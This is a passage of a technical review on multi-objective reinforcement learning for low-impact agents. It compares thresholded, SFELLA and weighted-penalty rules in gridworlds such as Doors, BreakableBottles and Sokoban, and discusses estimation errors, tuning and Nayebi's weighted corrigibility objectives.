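A low-impact agent could also go wrong if it keeps changing its choice between two options. Suppose an agent in Doors keeps switching between leaving the doors open, worth (45, −1), and closing them, worth (43, 0). Its estimate for the first step towards the doors may then settle near (44, −0.5), which no route achieves. That step fails an impact threshold of −0.3, so the agent takes the corridor for a return of 41, although closing the doors would have earned 43 with no lasting impact. A designer can look for this by comparing the estimates with the returns of actual runs.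 Here, an estimated impact of −0.5 is a clear sign, because the final impact is always 0 or −1.

For ESR, Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the agent learn the probabilities of the different return vectors instead of their average. In their example, it would then calculate 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9 for the better action. Another option, which they credit to Cai and colleagues, is to apply the utility function at every step to the reward accumulated so far and train an ordinary single-objective agent on the result. This removes interference because the agent learns utility directly, but it no longer has separate estimates for the task and for impact. The utility also has to be a single number, and a thresholded order can be written as one only if the designer makes assumptions about the range of possible returns.

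### Estimates that are too high

Q-learning tends to overestimate returns. Each update uses the next action with the highest estimated value, and when estimates contain random errors, that action's value is often overestimated. Neural networks make this worse by adding their own errors.

Overestimating the impact return makes damage look less likely than it is. Suppose a TLO-A agent in BreakableBottles has an impact threshold of −0.1, and the true impact return of carrying two bottles is −0.27. If the agent overestimates that return by 0.2, its estimate of −0.07 passes the threshold and it carries both bottles. The same error on every action would not change how the actions rank by impact, but it can change which ones pass the threshold.

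Vamplew and colleagues measured this sensitivity in a variant of Deep Sea Treasure, in which the submarine has ten Pareto-optimal policies. They left out learning and added errors directly to the true values of these policies. The agent then picked the policy that looked best under one of three rules:

- a weighted sum of treasure and time
- a threshold on time, with treasure as the second objective
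- Chebyshev distance, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point

They made 1,000 choices with each rule at each error size, drawing new weights or a new threshold every time. The largest error was 5 units. In one version, they added the same error to both objectives of every policy. In the other, they added a separate random error between zero and the maximum to each value.

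Given the same estimation errors, the weighted sum made no mistakes at any error size. The threshold rule made many mistakes even with the smallest errors, and with large ones it got almost every choice wrong. Chebyshev distance made some mistakes, but they were fewer and lost less utility than the threshold rule's. In one case, the time threshold was −13, and a policy that collected 18.5 units of treasure missed it by one step, taking 14. Overestimating the policy's time value by 2.5 made it appear to take 11.5 steps and moved it from eighth place to first.

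The mistakes become more common as the error grows relative to the gap between policies. If ten policies had finishing times spaced two steps apart, an overestimate of one step would let a policy that is too slow pass at half of all thresholds. An overestimate of two steps would do so at nearly all of them.

When each policy had a different error, all three rules made mistakes, but the weighted sum was still considerably more robust than the threshold rule. Chebyshev distance made more wrong choices than the weighted sum, but at larger errors it lost slightly less utility. Because the researchers chose the errors themselves, the experiment shows how much harm an overestimate does, but not how large overestimates become in training.

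You can notice this problem when a trained agent's policy causes more damage than its own estimates predict. A stricter threshold would leave room for the error, but it would also make the agent more likely to reject a useful action whose estimate is accurate. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that training a single-objective agent on utility may reduce the sensitivity to such errors, but they did not test this in this experiment.

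### Risks that come one after another

Suppose a robot has to cross two rooms full of glassware, and its impact threshold is −0.12. Each room has a careful path with no risk and a fast path with a 10% chance of breaking something. The fast path saves six steps in the first room and two in the second. The best plan is to take the fast path in the first room and the careful path in the second, which saves six steps at an expected impact of −0.1.

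Q-learning with a threshold finds a different plan. If the robot reaches the second room without breaking anything, its accumulated impact is 0 whichever path it took, and neither the state of the room nor the accumulated reward shows whether it took a risk. The fast path in the second room has an expected impact of −0.1, which passes the threshold, so the robot takes it. Going fast in both rooms would have an expected impact of −0.19, which fails, so the robot learns to go carefully in the first room. This plan saves two steps instead of six.

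Space Traders has the same structure. The ship can take any of three routes on each leg, and each leg's average travel time includes failed trips.

| Route | Chance of success per leg | Average time out | Average time back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Safe | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Teleporter | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The best single plan that completes at least 88% of missions is to go out directly and return by the safe route. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average. But an agent that has reached the planet compares only the routes home, and it takes the direct one because that succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the threshold. With that return route fixed, the agent has to go out by the safe route to keep the whole trip above 88%. This plan also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units.

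This explains why all 20 of Ding and colleagues' runs with a falling learning rate ended in the slower plan. With a constant rate, 13 of the 20 runs ended there and only one found the best plan, apparently by luck. Vamplew and colleagues trace the problem to Q-learning, which chooses each action from information about the current state and the current run. An agent that maximises SER must also consider the runs that never reached that state.

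Ding and colleagues changed the reward so that every failed mission received −1 on the success objective, and rescaled the threshold from 0.88 to 0.76 to match. The agent added up the average reward of each action it had taken, so after going out directly it reached the planet with a total of −0.1. Returning directly would bring this to 0.7, below the threshold, while the safe route would bring it to 0.9. All twenty runs found the best plan. Ding and colleagues then added one more state to the environment, which delayed the penalty for failing on the way out. The agent's total on reaching the planet was 0 again, and all twenty runs went back to the slower plan. A designer who uses this remedy therefore has to know where in the environment the risks show up.

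K-learning, a method by Vincent that Ding and colleagues describe, avoids the problem in most runs by using the entire history of a run to choose each action. However, the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Planning methods that compare whole policies also avoid the problem, but they need to know or learn the environment's probabilities. Policy-gradient methods evaluate a policy as a whole, so they don't depend on separate decisions in each state, though they tend to produce policies that choose actions at random.

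In this failure, training consistently settles on a policy that is worse than another available policy. In a small problem, a designer can check for this by listing the policies and comparing them. In a larger problem, one possible test is to force the agent to take a risk early and be careful later, then compare its average return with that of the policy it learned.

### When the agent never reaches the goal

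Tercan and Prabhu found another class of problems in which thresholded Q-learning fails, where the main objective is to reach a goal and the secondary objectives depend on the route taken. A low-impact agent that puts its task first faces this kind of problem.

In the building with the jammed doors, such an agent can wait forever. Suppose its threshold on the task is 40 and impact comes second. Going through the doors has a task return of 45 and an impact of −1. Waiting one step first lowers the task return to 44, which still passes. If the agent estimates each objective separately, its task estimate for waiting is based on leaving on the next step, while its impact estimate is based on never opening a door. Waiting therefore looks like (44, 0), which the agent prefers to (45, −1). The estimates are the same on the next step, so it waits again.

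If the agent adds its past rewards to its estimates, it stops waiting after five steps, because leaving then gives a total of 40 and waiting once more would give 39. Using the same next action to update both objectives, as the gridworld agents do, also removes the contradiction between the two estimates.

Vamplew and colleagues tested the effect of tracking past rewards in Deep Sea Treasure, with a time threshold of −16 and 20 runs for each version of the agent. The best policy collects a treasure worth 50 in 14 steps. After 13 steps, the agent is directly above this treasure and six steps from one worth 124. An agent that doesn't track past rewards counts only those six steps against the limit of 16, so it heads for the larger treasure and finishes after 19 steps. As it learns that this direction leads to late arrivals, it turns to the small treasures near the start and ends up with a very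 poor return. The agent that tracked its past rewards found the best policy.

Tercan and Prabhu trace these failures to the Bellman equation, which Q-learning relies on. It sets the value of a state equal to the next reward plus the value of the state that follows. The equation doesn't hold for thresholded orders, so Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. They also cite Li and Czarnecki's work on urban driving, which found that capping the values during learning adds a bias. The bias is particularly harmful with neural networks, and Li and Czarnecki used slack instead.

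The convergence proofs in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* don't remove the difficulty. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the small tolerance in those proofs amounts to a strict ordering of objectives, while a task threshold of 40 in a building where 45 is possible deliberately gives up some of the higher-priority objective. They therefore turned to policy gradients, which don't need an optimal value function.

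### What a weighted sum avoids

The single-penalty agent avoids several of these failures because its score is additive. The weighted score of an average return equals the average of the weighted scores, so ESR and SER lead to the same policy, and value function interference does not occur. If two later actions tie, every mixture of them has the same score as either one. As under a strict order, the agent can ignore past rewards, including risks it has already survived, because it has no overall limit to keep to.

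Noise still affects a weighted sum, but the loss stays in proportion to the error. Suppose the penalty weight is 20 in the bottles world where only pairs count. An error of 0.04 in the impact estimate changes the score by 0.8, which can reverse a choice only between actions less than 0.8 points apart, so it can't make an agent give up a delivery worth tens of points. With a threshold, a small error can cause a large loss. In an example adapted from Ding and colleagues, missing a success threshold of 0.88 lowers the user's utility by 100. One action has value (1.0, 5), so its utility is 5, and another has value (0.85, 6), so its utility is 6 − 100 = −94. An error of 0.05 makes the second action look like (0.90, 6), and the agent loses 99 points by choosing it.

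Overestimating every action's value by the same amount doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the actions, but uneven overestimation can.

The reliability comes with a restriction on what the agent can learn. In Space Traders, no weight leads to the best single plan, which is to go out directly and return by the safe route. A weighted sum can find two other plans: taking the safe route both ways, or teleporting out and returning by the safe route. An agent that teleports in 65% of its runs and takes the safe route both ways in the rest completes 90% of missions and averages 13.2 units of time, compared with 14.5 for the best single plan. But each time it teleports, it accepts a 15% chance of failure.

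## Gridworld results against single-penalty agents

A weighted sum is less sensitive to errors in the agent's estimates, while a threshold can select policies that no choice of weight would produce. To learn which advantage matters more, researchers have to train both kinds of agent in the same environment. Two groups have come close to doing this, using four gridworlds: Doors, BreakableBottles, UnbreakableBottles and Sokoban.

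The experiments follow the protocol of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with true performance, R*, hidden from the agent. Online performance is the average R* over all training episodes, including the early ones, when the agent acts almost at random. Offline performance is the average R* of the finished policy. Online performance matters most for a robot that learns in a real building, because it breaks real things as it learns, while offline performance matters more for a robot that trains in a simulator.

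### Pushing a box in Sokoban

In the Sokoban gridworld, a box stands between the agent and the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. Pushing the box sideways takes more steps but lets the agent push it back later.

The task objective is −1 per step and +50 for reaching the goal. The potential is −1 whenever the box is away from its original cell and 0 otherwise. True performance deducts 25 for each wall that touches the box at the end, so a box in a corner costs 50. Trained agents end up with an R* of either −4 or 40, which corresponds to these two routes:

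| Route | Moves | Task return | Final impact | True performance (R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushed into the corner | 5 | 46 | −1 | −4 |
| Box pushed aside, then put back | 11 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The agent could also push the box aside and leave it there. The two-valued potential scores this as −1, the same as pushing the box into the corner, although only the corner push is irreversible. An agent's impact score therefore doesn't improve until it has put the box all the way back. The careful route takes six extra moves, so a single-penalty agent chooses it only if its penalty weight is above 6.

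### A baseline that ignored impact

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* tested several action-selection rules based on lexicographic ordering. Smith and colleagues name TLO-A, which puts a threshold on impact alone, as the best performer in that study. The thresholded rules found policies that balanced the two objectives, although the agents sometimes stalled during training.

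The baseline in this experiment was a single-objective Q-learning agent that learned from the task reward alone, which made it equivalent to a single-penalty agent with a penalty weight of 0. With accurate estimates, such an agent takes the fastest route in every environment. Its R* is then −4 in Sokoban (the best available route scores 40), 25 in Doors (best 43), about 28 in BreakableBottles (best 36) and 43.7 in UnbreakableBottles (best 43.7). Beating this baseline shows that an agent benefited from information about impact, but the comparison can't show whether a priority order uses that information better than a penalty does.

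### A weighted sum with a weight of 1

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas added a weighted-sum agent to the comparison. It gives both objectives a weight of 1, so it is a single-penalty agent with w = 1. The table shows the mean R* over 100 runs for this agent, SFELLA (the curve that is logarithmic for gains and exponential for losses) and TLO-A, all with the original reward scales.

| Gridworld | Sum, online | Sum, offline | SFELLA, online | SFELLA, offline | TLO-A, online | TLO-A, offline |
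|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 27.42 | 6.54 | 36.00 | 1.81 | 36.00 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 25.00 | 4.38 | 43.00 | 3.87 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | −4.00 | −10.29 | 4.36 | 10.76 | 40.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 43.70 | 27.99 | 43.64 | 27.09 | 43.63 |

TLO-A's final policy is the best available in three worlds and within 0.1 points of the best in the fourth. No other rule could improve on it much offline, so Smith and his co-workers concentrated on online performance.

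The weighted-sum agent scores about the same as an agent that ignores impact, because a weight of 1 is too small to change its route in any of the four worlds. In Sokoban, leaving the box in the corner scores 46 − 1 = 45, against 40 for putting it back. In BreakableBottles, carrying two bottles at once scores 41.6 − 0.27 = 41.3, against 36 for carrying one at a time.

With accurate estimates, these choices change only once the weight reaches 2 in Doors, 6 in Sokoban and just over 20 in BreakableBottles. In UnbreakableBottles, the fast plan has no lasting impact, so no weight makes it the wrong choice. A single weight of 25 should therefore give the best route in all four worlds. When Smith and his co-workers multiplied the impact reward by 100, the weighted sum reached the best available offline score in three worlds and matched TLO-A's 43.62 in the fourth.

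The published gap between TLO-A and the sum is mostly due to tuning. The sum used an untuned weight of 1, while TLO-A's threshold, as Smith and colleagues note, had been fine-tuned for these environments.

### Why SFELLA and TLO-A differ

In BreakableBottles, SFELLA and TLO-A finish with the same policy, but SFELLA scores 4.7 more points per episode during training. Part of the difference comes from runs in which TLO-A stalls while holding two bottles. SFELLA's impact score also improves earlier, so it doesn't gain its lead by breaking more bottles.

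Smith and his co-workers suspected that SFELLA learns faster because its curve is smooth. To test this, they rounded the Q-values for one objective to the nearest multiple of a fixed step before applying the curve. SFELLA's online score in BreakableBottles was 6.61 with impact estimates rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 with a step of 1, and 1.39 with a step of 100, which is slightly below the unit-weight sum. The decline fits their explanation, but rounding also hides risk. An expected impact of −0.27 rounds to 0 when the step is 1, so carrying two bottles looks safe, and a step of 100 hides every impact in this world. The lower scores could therefore come from slower learning or from missing information.

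The order reverses in Sokoban, where TLO-A puts the box back in every run. SFELLA's offline score of 4.36 is an average of two very different outcomes. The mean is 4.36 if 19 of 100 runs end with the box back in place, scoring 40 each, and 81 end with it in the corner, scoring −4 each.

SFELLA probably fails here because of the order in which the agent learns things. The shape of its curve doesn't explain the failure, since applying it to the totals of the two routes gives 3.71 for putting the box back and 2.13 for the corner, so an agent with accurate estimates would put the box back. But pushing the box aside looks like a loss until the agent has learned that it can put the box back, and early attempts to do so take many steps. SFELLA magnifies this loss, turning a task estimate of −10 into about −22,000, which rules the action out before its impact estimate can improve. By the time the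 estimates recover, the agent rarely explores. TLO-A compares impact first, so a better impact estimate is enough to make it try the slow route, however long the route takes. Smith and colleagues similarly guess that in Sokoban it may matter especially to get impact right before pursuing the task.

In an earlier version of the same test, published in a workshop paper, Smith and colleagues reported an online score of 11.06 for SFELLA in Sokoban, slightly ahead of TLO-A's 10.91. SFELLA's later score is −10.29. All five agents in the workshop results scored either about 11 or about −15 in Sokoban, as one or a few runs per agent would produce. If SFELLA finds the careful route in about a fifth of its runs, a single run could score near 11 by luck. In Doors, TLO-A led SFELLA by 4.51 to 4.31 in the workshop paper but trailed by 3.87 to 4.38 in the version with 100 runs.

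In UnbreakableBottles, the agent ends up carrying both bottles under all three rules. The rules most sensitive to impact do slightly worse during training, probably because the agent avoids drops before it has learned how easy they are to undo. The preprint's text describes the differences in this environment as insignificant for every rule except ELA, but its table marks them as significant at p < 0.001. With 100 runs, a difference of one or two points can be statistically reliable and still be too small to matter.

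The shapes of the other two curves with published default scores can explain their results. SEBA penalises an impact of −1 exactly as much as the unit-weight sum does, and its online scores in the four worlds are within 0.06 of the sum's. ELA hardly distinguishes a short successful route from a long one, which lowers its online scores in Doors (−9.33) and UnbreakableBottles (16.35). In Sokoban, ELA scores 5.28, well above SFELLA, because it barely penalises the six extra moves once the agent reliably reaches the goal.

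### Applying the curve to rewards

Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with the curve applied to each reward as it arrived, not to the Q-values. They expected this to make the agent more cautious, because a large penalty would then affect its estimates more strongly.

The change made SFELLA worse. It lost its lead over TLO-A in BreakableBottles and did much worse than TLO-A in Doors, though it still outperformed TLO-A in UnbreakableBottles under some conditions. With the original scales, it failed to limit its impact in BreakableBottles. Smith and his co-workers found this counterintuitive and suggested that the large penalties might have stopped the agent from exploring.

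A simpler explanation follows from the arithmetic. Smith and his co-workers assumed that both versions approach the same values in the long run, but curving each reward before summing gives a different result from curving the sum. When each reward is curved separately, a step and a broken bottle each carry a penalty of 1.72, so they still count equally, as in the unit-weight sum. The reward of 50 for finishing shrinks to 3.9, and the logarithm no longer dampens the penalty for a long route.

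In BreakableBottles, the average total is about −8.2 for carrying two bottles and −14.2 for carrying one at a time, so the agent should carry two even if it explores enough and its estimates are exact. The same thing happens in Doors. The change does less harm in UnbreakableBottles, where speed is the right goal. A designer who wants SFELLA's caution about whole outcomes has to apply the curve to returns.

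### The comparison nobody has run

Most work on side effects uses more elaborate penalties than a check for open doors, such as relative reachability, attainable utility and a related penalty for losing the ability to complete possible future tasks. No published experiment appears to compare a thresholded agent with a single-penalty agent in the same environment using any of these three penalties.

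The evidence comes from two separate lines of work. Experiments by Smith and colleagues keep the impact measure fixed and change the rule for combining it with the task. Work on reachability keeps the rule fixed, as a weighted penalty, and changes the measure or its baseline. Their scores can't be combined because the environments, reward scales and definitions of true performance differ.

The four gridworlds let us predict some effects of using a different impact measure. In Sokoban, relative reachability that ignores travel time would penalise pushing the box into the corner, since the agent can never get it out. It wouldn't penalise pushing the box aside, because the agent can still restore it, so a reachability agent would have no reason to spend extra moves putting it back. Whether this counts as a failure depends on R*, which deducts 25 if the box ends up against a wall, even if the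 agent could move it again. In Doors, the same measure would ignore the open doors. A thresholded agent that used reachability would behave the same way in both environments, because a threshold can't recover information that the measure leaves out.

The potential-based measure suits the four worlds unusually well because both it and R* depend on what is still disturbed at the end of the run. If TLO-A with a potential were compared directly with a single-penalty agent using relative reachability, a difference in results could therefore come from the measure or from the rule (thresholded or single-penalty). Training four agents, one for each combination of measure and rule, could separate the two effects.

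### Running a fair comparison

BreakableBottles is a convenient place to start because the Farama Foundation's MO-Gymnasium library includes it. The experimenter has to combine the library's separate rewards for time and deliveries, at 25 points per bottle, to match the published task objective.

- **Use the same learner.** Both agents should have the same impact reward, learning rate and exploration schedule. Softmax-t works for a weighted sum as well as for a threshold.
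- **Tune both numbers.** Each agent should get the same number of tuning runs. Useful weights can differ by orders of magnitude, so a grid such as 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 is better than evenly spaced values. The thresholds should run from 0 down to the impact of the most damaging route. In the four gridworlds, the hand-calculated minimum weights give a quick check on the learner.
- **Tune and test on different layouts.** The experimenter can use R* to choose the weight and the threshold on one set of buildings, then freeze both numbers and test them on buildings with other distances and doors. Tuning on the test layout would give both agents information that a designer doesn't have.
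- **Keep the outcomes separate.** Online and offline scores answer different questions, and a mean such as 4.36 can describe a policy that no agent learned. The results should include the task return, the damage and the number of runs that ended on each route.
- **Decide what the agent receives after training.** If the experimenter switches off the rewards along with the learning, a thresholded agent may lose part of the augmented state that Vamplew and Foale describe, while a single-penalty agent loses nothing. A fair test supplies real or predicted rewards to the thresholded agent and reports that it needs them.

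With accurate estimates, any weight above about 20 and any threshold above −0.27 and up to 0 lead to the same routes in all four worlds, because each world has a good route with no lasting impact. These worlds can therefore be used to compare how quickly and reliably agents learn, but not whether one tuned rule reaches better policies than the other.

The Doors layout with faulty latches and the Bottles world that accepts only pairs would test that. The Doors layout should favour TLO-A, and the Bottles world may favour the single-penalty agent.

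## Is a threshold easier to choose than a penalty weight?

A weight and a threshold can lead to different policies when the agent has to accept some damage to do the job better, which is not the case in the four gridworlds.

### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies. The careless policy earns a task return of 10 and does 4 units of damage, written (10, 4). The moderate policy gives (6, 2) and the careful policy gives (4, 0). Damage is counted in positive numbers here, so an impact threshold of −2 becomes a damage limit of 2.

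With a penalty weight w, the careless policy scores 10 − 4w, the moderate one 6 − 2w and the careful one 4. The moderate policy beats the careless one only if w is above 2 and the careful one only if w is below 1, so no weight selects it. As w rises past 1.5, the agent switches directly from careless to careful. TLO-A with a limit of 2 rules out the careless policy and picks the moderate one, because its reward of 6 is higher than the careful policy's 4.

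No penalty weight makes the moderate policy the best choice. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the careless and careful policies averages (7, 2), which is one point better than the moderate policy for the same average damage. Under any weight, the coin toss scores the average of the two policies' scores, so at least one of them scores as well as the coin toss and therefore better than the moderate policy.

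The same thing happens whenever a policy lies below the straight line between two others on a graph of task return against damage. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents with different weights in a version of Deep Sea Treasure where many good policies lie below such lines. They used 11 weight combinations for two objectives and 64 in an environment with three. They concluded that the results depend heavily on the shape of the trade-off, and that weights covering the whole trade-off are hard to find.

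The coin toss also answers the example. If only averages matter, nobody needs the moderate policy, because the coin toss's average of (7, 2) is better. A designer might still prefer the moderate policy because it never does more than 2 units of damage, while the coin toss does 4 in half its runs. This reason doesn't apply if the moderate policy's 2 is itself an average of runs with 4 units of damage and runs with none.

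The Doors layout with faulty latches has this weakness. Closing the doors gives (43, −0.6), because a door swings open again in 60% of runs. An agent that leaves the doors open in 60% of its runs and takes the corridor in the rest has the same chance of an open door and averages 43.4 on the task. TLO-A selects the door-closing policy, which no weight would select, but the only advantage of that policy over the mixture is that the agent behaves the same way every time.

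A designer who thinks 4 units of damage are more than twice as bad as 2 can also build this into the penalty by squaring each run's total damage. The three policies then score 10 − 16w, 6 − 4w and 4, and any weight between 1/3 and 1/2 now selects the moderate policy. But the designer has to choose the penalty's shape as well as its weight.

### Limits, multipliers and single runs

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the expected task return subject to a limit on expected impact. With a limit of 2, the best solution in the example is the coin toss. The usual method uses a Lagrange multiplier for the limit, which works like a penalty weight and equals 1.5 in the example. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 lets the agent be careless in three runs out of four, which increases its average task return by 1.5, from 7 to 8.5.

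Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a designer can therefore use a penalty weight to communicate a constraint. This can be imprecise. In the example, the corresponding weight is 1.5 for every limit between 0 and 4, so it doesn't identify the limit the designer had in mind. An agent with a fixed weight of 1.5 is indifferent between the careless and careful policies and may be careless in every run.

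A learning agent can adjust the penalty weight as it trains, raising it when damage exceeds the limit and lowering it when damage is below it. Suppose the weight starts at 1.6 and changes by 0.1 for each unit of damage above or below a limit of 2. At 1.6, the careful policy scores 4 and the careless one 3.6, so the agent is careful. Its damage is 2 below the limit, so the weight falls to 1.4. The careless policy now scores higher, at 4.4, so the agent is careless and the weight returns to 1.6. The agent keeps alternating and averages a reward of 7 and damage of 2, although each run is either careful or careless. If training stops, the final policy depends on the last weight.

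Attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose its penalty weight, so Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a similar update to hold the long-run rate of violations at a level the user sets. Agents with spending budgets have the same problem. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes a cost penalty as a single trade-off between success and spending, which doesn't directly control how often the agent overspends. It instead gives each budget a multiplier that responds to the rate of overspending.

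A limit on a rate or an average still allows bad runs. To keep every run within 2 units of damage, the agent has to track the damage so far and reject any action that might take the total above 2, however small the chance. TLO-A compares averages, so it guarantees this only when outcomes are certain.

### Weights large enough to act as a strict order

If the numbers of states and actions are finite, a large enough weight w makes a single-penalty agent behave like one that puts impact strictly first. Let D be the largest difference in task return between any two policies and δ the smallest nonzero difference in expected impact. If w is greater than D/δ, no gain in task return can outweigh even the smallest increase in expected impact, so task return matters only when choosing between policies with equal expected impact.

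In the three-policy example, D is 6 and δ is 2, so any weight above 3 is certain to work, although 1.5 is the actual switching point. In the building with jammed doors and a limit of 100 steps, D is 145 and δ is 1, so the agent stays at the start for any weight above 145.

Small risks require much larger weights. If two policies differ only by a one-in-a-thousand chance of an open door, δ is 0.001 and the required weight is a thousand times larger than if the door were certain to be open. With continuous actions, there may be no smallest difference. Suppose a robot gains √x in task reward by allowing x units of damage. With weight w, it allows 1/(4w²) units, which gets smaller as w grows but never reaches zero.

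Very large weights also make learning harder. With a weight of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the impact estimate changes an action's score by 10 points. Qiu and colleagues add that using extreme weights to search for a policy wastes training data and does not guarantee that the agent respects the priorities.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses gaps between weights to rank safety goals above the task. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which have these weights from highest to lowest:

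- α₁ for deferring to people
- α₂ for keeping the off-switch usable
- α₃ for telling the truth
- α₄ for low impact, with a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe everything
- α₅ for the task

The task score always lies between −B and B. For low impact to take priority over the task, the weights must satisfy

α₄ > (2B / |c|) · α₅

where |c| is the smallest nonzero impact penalty. This is the D/δ rule again, since the agent can gain at most 2B on the task by choosing an option with more impact, and it loses at least |c|α₄. With B = 1, a task weight of 1 and a smallest penalty of 0.1, the impact weight must exceed 20.

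With a weight just above the minimum, even small errors can allow frequent violations. Nayebi proves that the probability of an avoidable impact is at most ε/(|c|α₄ − 2Bα₅), where ε combines the errors in learning the scores and in planning. With an impact weight α₄ of 21, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of 0.01 allows violations in up to 10% of cases. A weight of 40 lowers that limit to 0.5% for the same ε. But ε measures error in the weighted total, so a larger weight also magnifies any mistake in the impact score.

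These results are for an agent that makes one decision. Over many steps, a safe choice now could reduce later rewards, and the gaps must also cover that loss. The loss can be as large as 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights plus Bα₅. Nayebi concludes that, for a smallest penalty of 1, large enough weights exist if the discount factor γ is below 1/3.

The condition is stricter than that, because the other three safety weights must be larger than α₄. The four weights therefore sum to more than 4α₄, and the possible later loss exceeds 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ). Since the gap is at most α₄, γ must be below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, the 50-point goal reward in Doors, which comes seven steps after the first move of the best route, is discounted to about a hundred-thousandth of a point. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards (capping their size). Nayebi leaves automatic calibration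 of the gaps to future work, so the designer still chooses them by hand.

### What happens when the rewards change scale

Theory shows which policies a weight or threshold can select, but designers also need to know how precisely they must set it. The best evidence comes from Smith and colleagues, who multiplied either the task reward or the impact reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and retrained their agents 100 times under each condition, without adjusting TLO-A's threshold to match.

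Rescaling the task reward hardly affected TLO-A. Its online score in Sokoban stayed between 10.76 and 10.88 across all five scales, including the original. This is expected, because multiplying every task return by the same positive number does not change how TLO-A ranks the options, and softmax-t exploration depends only on that ranking. The small differences must therefore be random variation between runs, and they show how much variation to expect. In the other three worlds, the scores varied by 0.17 to 0.24.

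Rescaling the impact reward had a much larger effect. The table gives mean online true performance, with the original reward scale in the middle column.

| World and rule | Impact × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles, TLO-A | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.81 | −0.22 | −0.48 |
| BreakableBottles, weighted sum | 1.47 | 1.37 | 1.48 | 5.61 | 6.05 |
| Doors, TLO-A | −0.49 | −0.63 | 3.87 | 3.63 | 2.82 |
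| Doors, weighted sum | −0.48 | −0.52 | −0.47 | 5.75 | 3.95 |
| Sokoban, TLO-A | −14.97 | −14.95 | 10.76 | 10.72 | 10.49 |
| Sokoban, weighted sum | −14.98 | −14.99 | −14.97 | −14.95 | 10.86 |
| UnbreakableBottles, TLO-A | 28.79 | 28.72 | 27.09 | 23.37 | 14.60 |
| UnbreakableBottles, weighted sum | 28.74 | 28.77 | 28.76 | 28.72 | 27.42 |

Multiplying the impact reward by 0.1 while keeping the threshold fixed is the same as making the threshold ten times looser. A box in the corner then counts as −0.1, which evidently met the threshold, and TLO-A did as badly in Sokoban as an agent that ignores impact. At the original scale, an expected impact of −0.27 in BreakableBottles evidently did not meet it. If all four worlds had the same threshold, it was between −0.27 and about −0.1, so loosening it tenfold removed the protection.

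Multiplying the impact reward by 10 or 100 makes the threshold stricter. The agent still avoided damage in Sokoban and Doors, and its scores fell only slightly. They fell much more in UnbreakableBottles, where dropping a bottle is harmless if the agent picks it up. A likely reason is that small errors in the impact estimates exceed the stricter threshold, so the agent hesitates over harmless actions.

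For the weighted sum, only the ratio between the two scales matters. Multiplying impact by 100 is equivalent to multiplying the task reward by 0.01, and the two changes gave similar scores in the four worlds: 6.05, 3.95, 10.86 and 27.42 for the first, and 6.01, 4.05, 10.82 and 27.31 for the second. The nine conditions therefore tested only five different weights, from 0.01 to 100.

A hand-calculated weight is a rough guide to what an agent will learn, as the results near the switching points show. In Sokoban, the calculated minimum weight is 6, but the weighted sum still scored −14.95 at a weight of 10, probably because the agent had settled on pushing the box into the corner before it learned to put the box back efficiently. In BreakableBottles, the score rose to 5.61 at a weight of 10, although accurate estimates would favour carrying two bottles until the weight passes 20. A few early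 breakages may have pushed the agent towards the cautious plan.

With a weight of 100, the weighted sum matched or beat TLO-A at its original scale in all four worlds. The margins in Doors and Sokoban are within random variation, but the one in BreakableBottles, 6.05 against 1.81, is not. This does not show that a weight is the better choice, because the weight was chosen after the scores were known, just as TLO-A's threshold had been tuned for these worlds. The experiment does not show whether a designer could set the weight or the threshold correctly for a new building.

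SFELLA has no threshold, but its results also depended on the scale of the rewards. In Sokoban, it scored −10.29 at the original scale, 10.92 with the impact reward multiplied by 10, and 3.76 with it multiplied by 100. In Doors, it did best with the impact reward multiplied by 0.1, scoring 8.29. At that scale, an open door lowers utility by about 0.11, which is still more than the 0.04 lost by taking the two extra steps. In BreakableBottles, changing the task scale had little effect, with scores from 5.51 to 6.54, because the logarithm compresses large rewards.

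### What rounding shows about thresholds

Smith and colleagues rounded SFELLA's estimates, which makes it more like a thresholded rule because rounding creates boundaries between impacts that count and impacts that don't. Rounding impact to the nearest whole unit puts a boundary at −0.5. That hid the risk of carrying two bottles in BreakableBottles and lowered SFELLA's score there. In Doors, an open door still has an impact of −1 after rounding, and SFELLA scored 4.64 against TLO-A's 3.96. Rounding to the nearest 100 puts the boundary at −50, and SFELLA's score in Doors fell to −1.02.

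Coarse estimates therefore caused few problems when the boundary separated harmless options from harmful ones. Rounding the task estimates in steps of 0.01 or 1 had almost no effect, but a step of 100 was far more damaging. Scores fell to −40.38 in BreakableBottles and −39.01 in Doors, because every return between −50 and 50 looked the same and the agent had little reason to finish quickly. The Sokoban results are harder to interpret because the agent scored about −18 even with the finest rounding.

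Smith and colleagues describe TLO-A as a curve with a very large step at a tuned position. They expect that SFELLA with large steps would do no worse than TLO-A if the positions of SFELLA's steps were also tuned, but they did not test this.

### What each number asks of the designer

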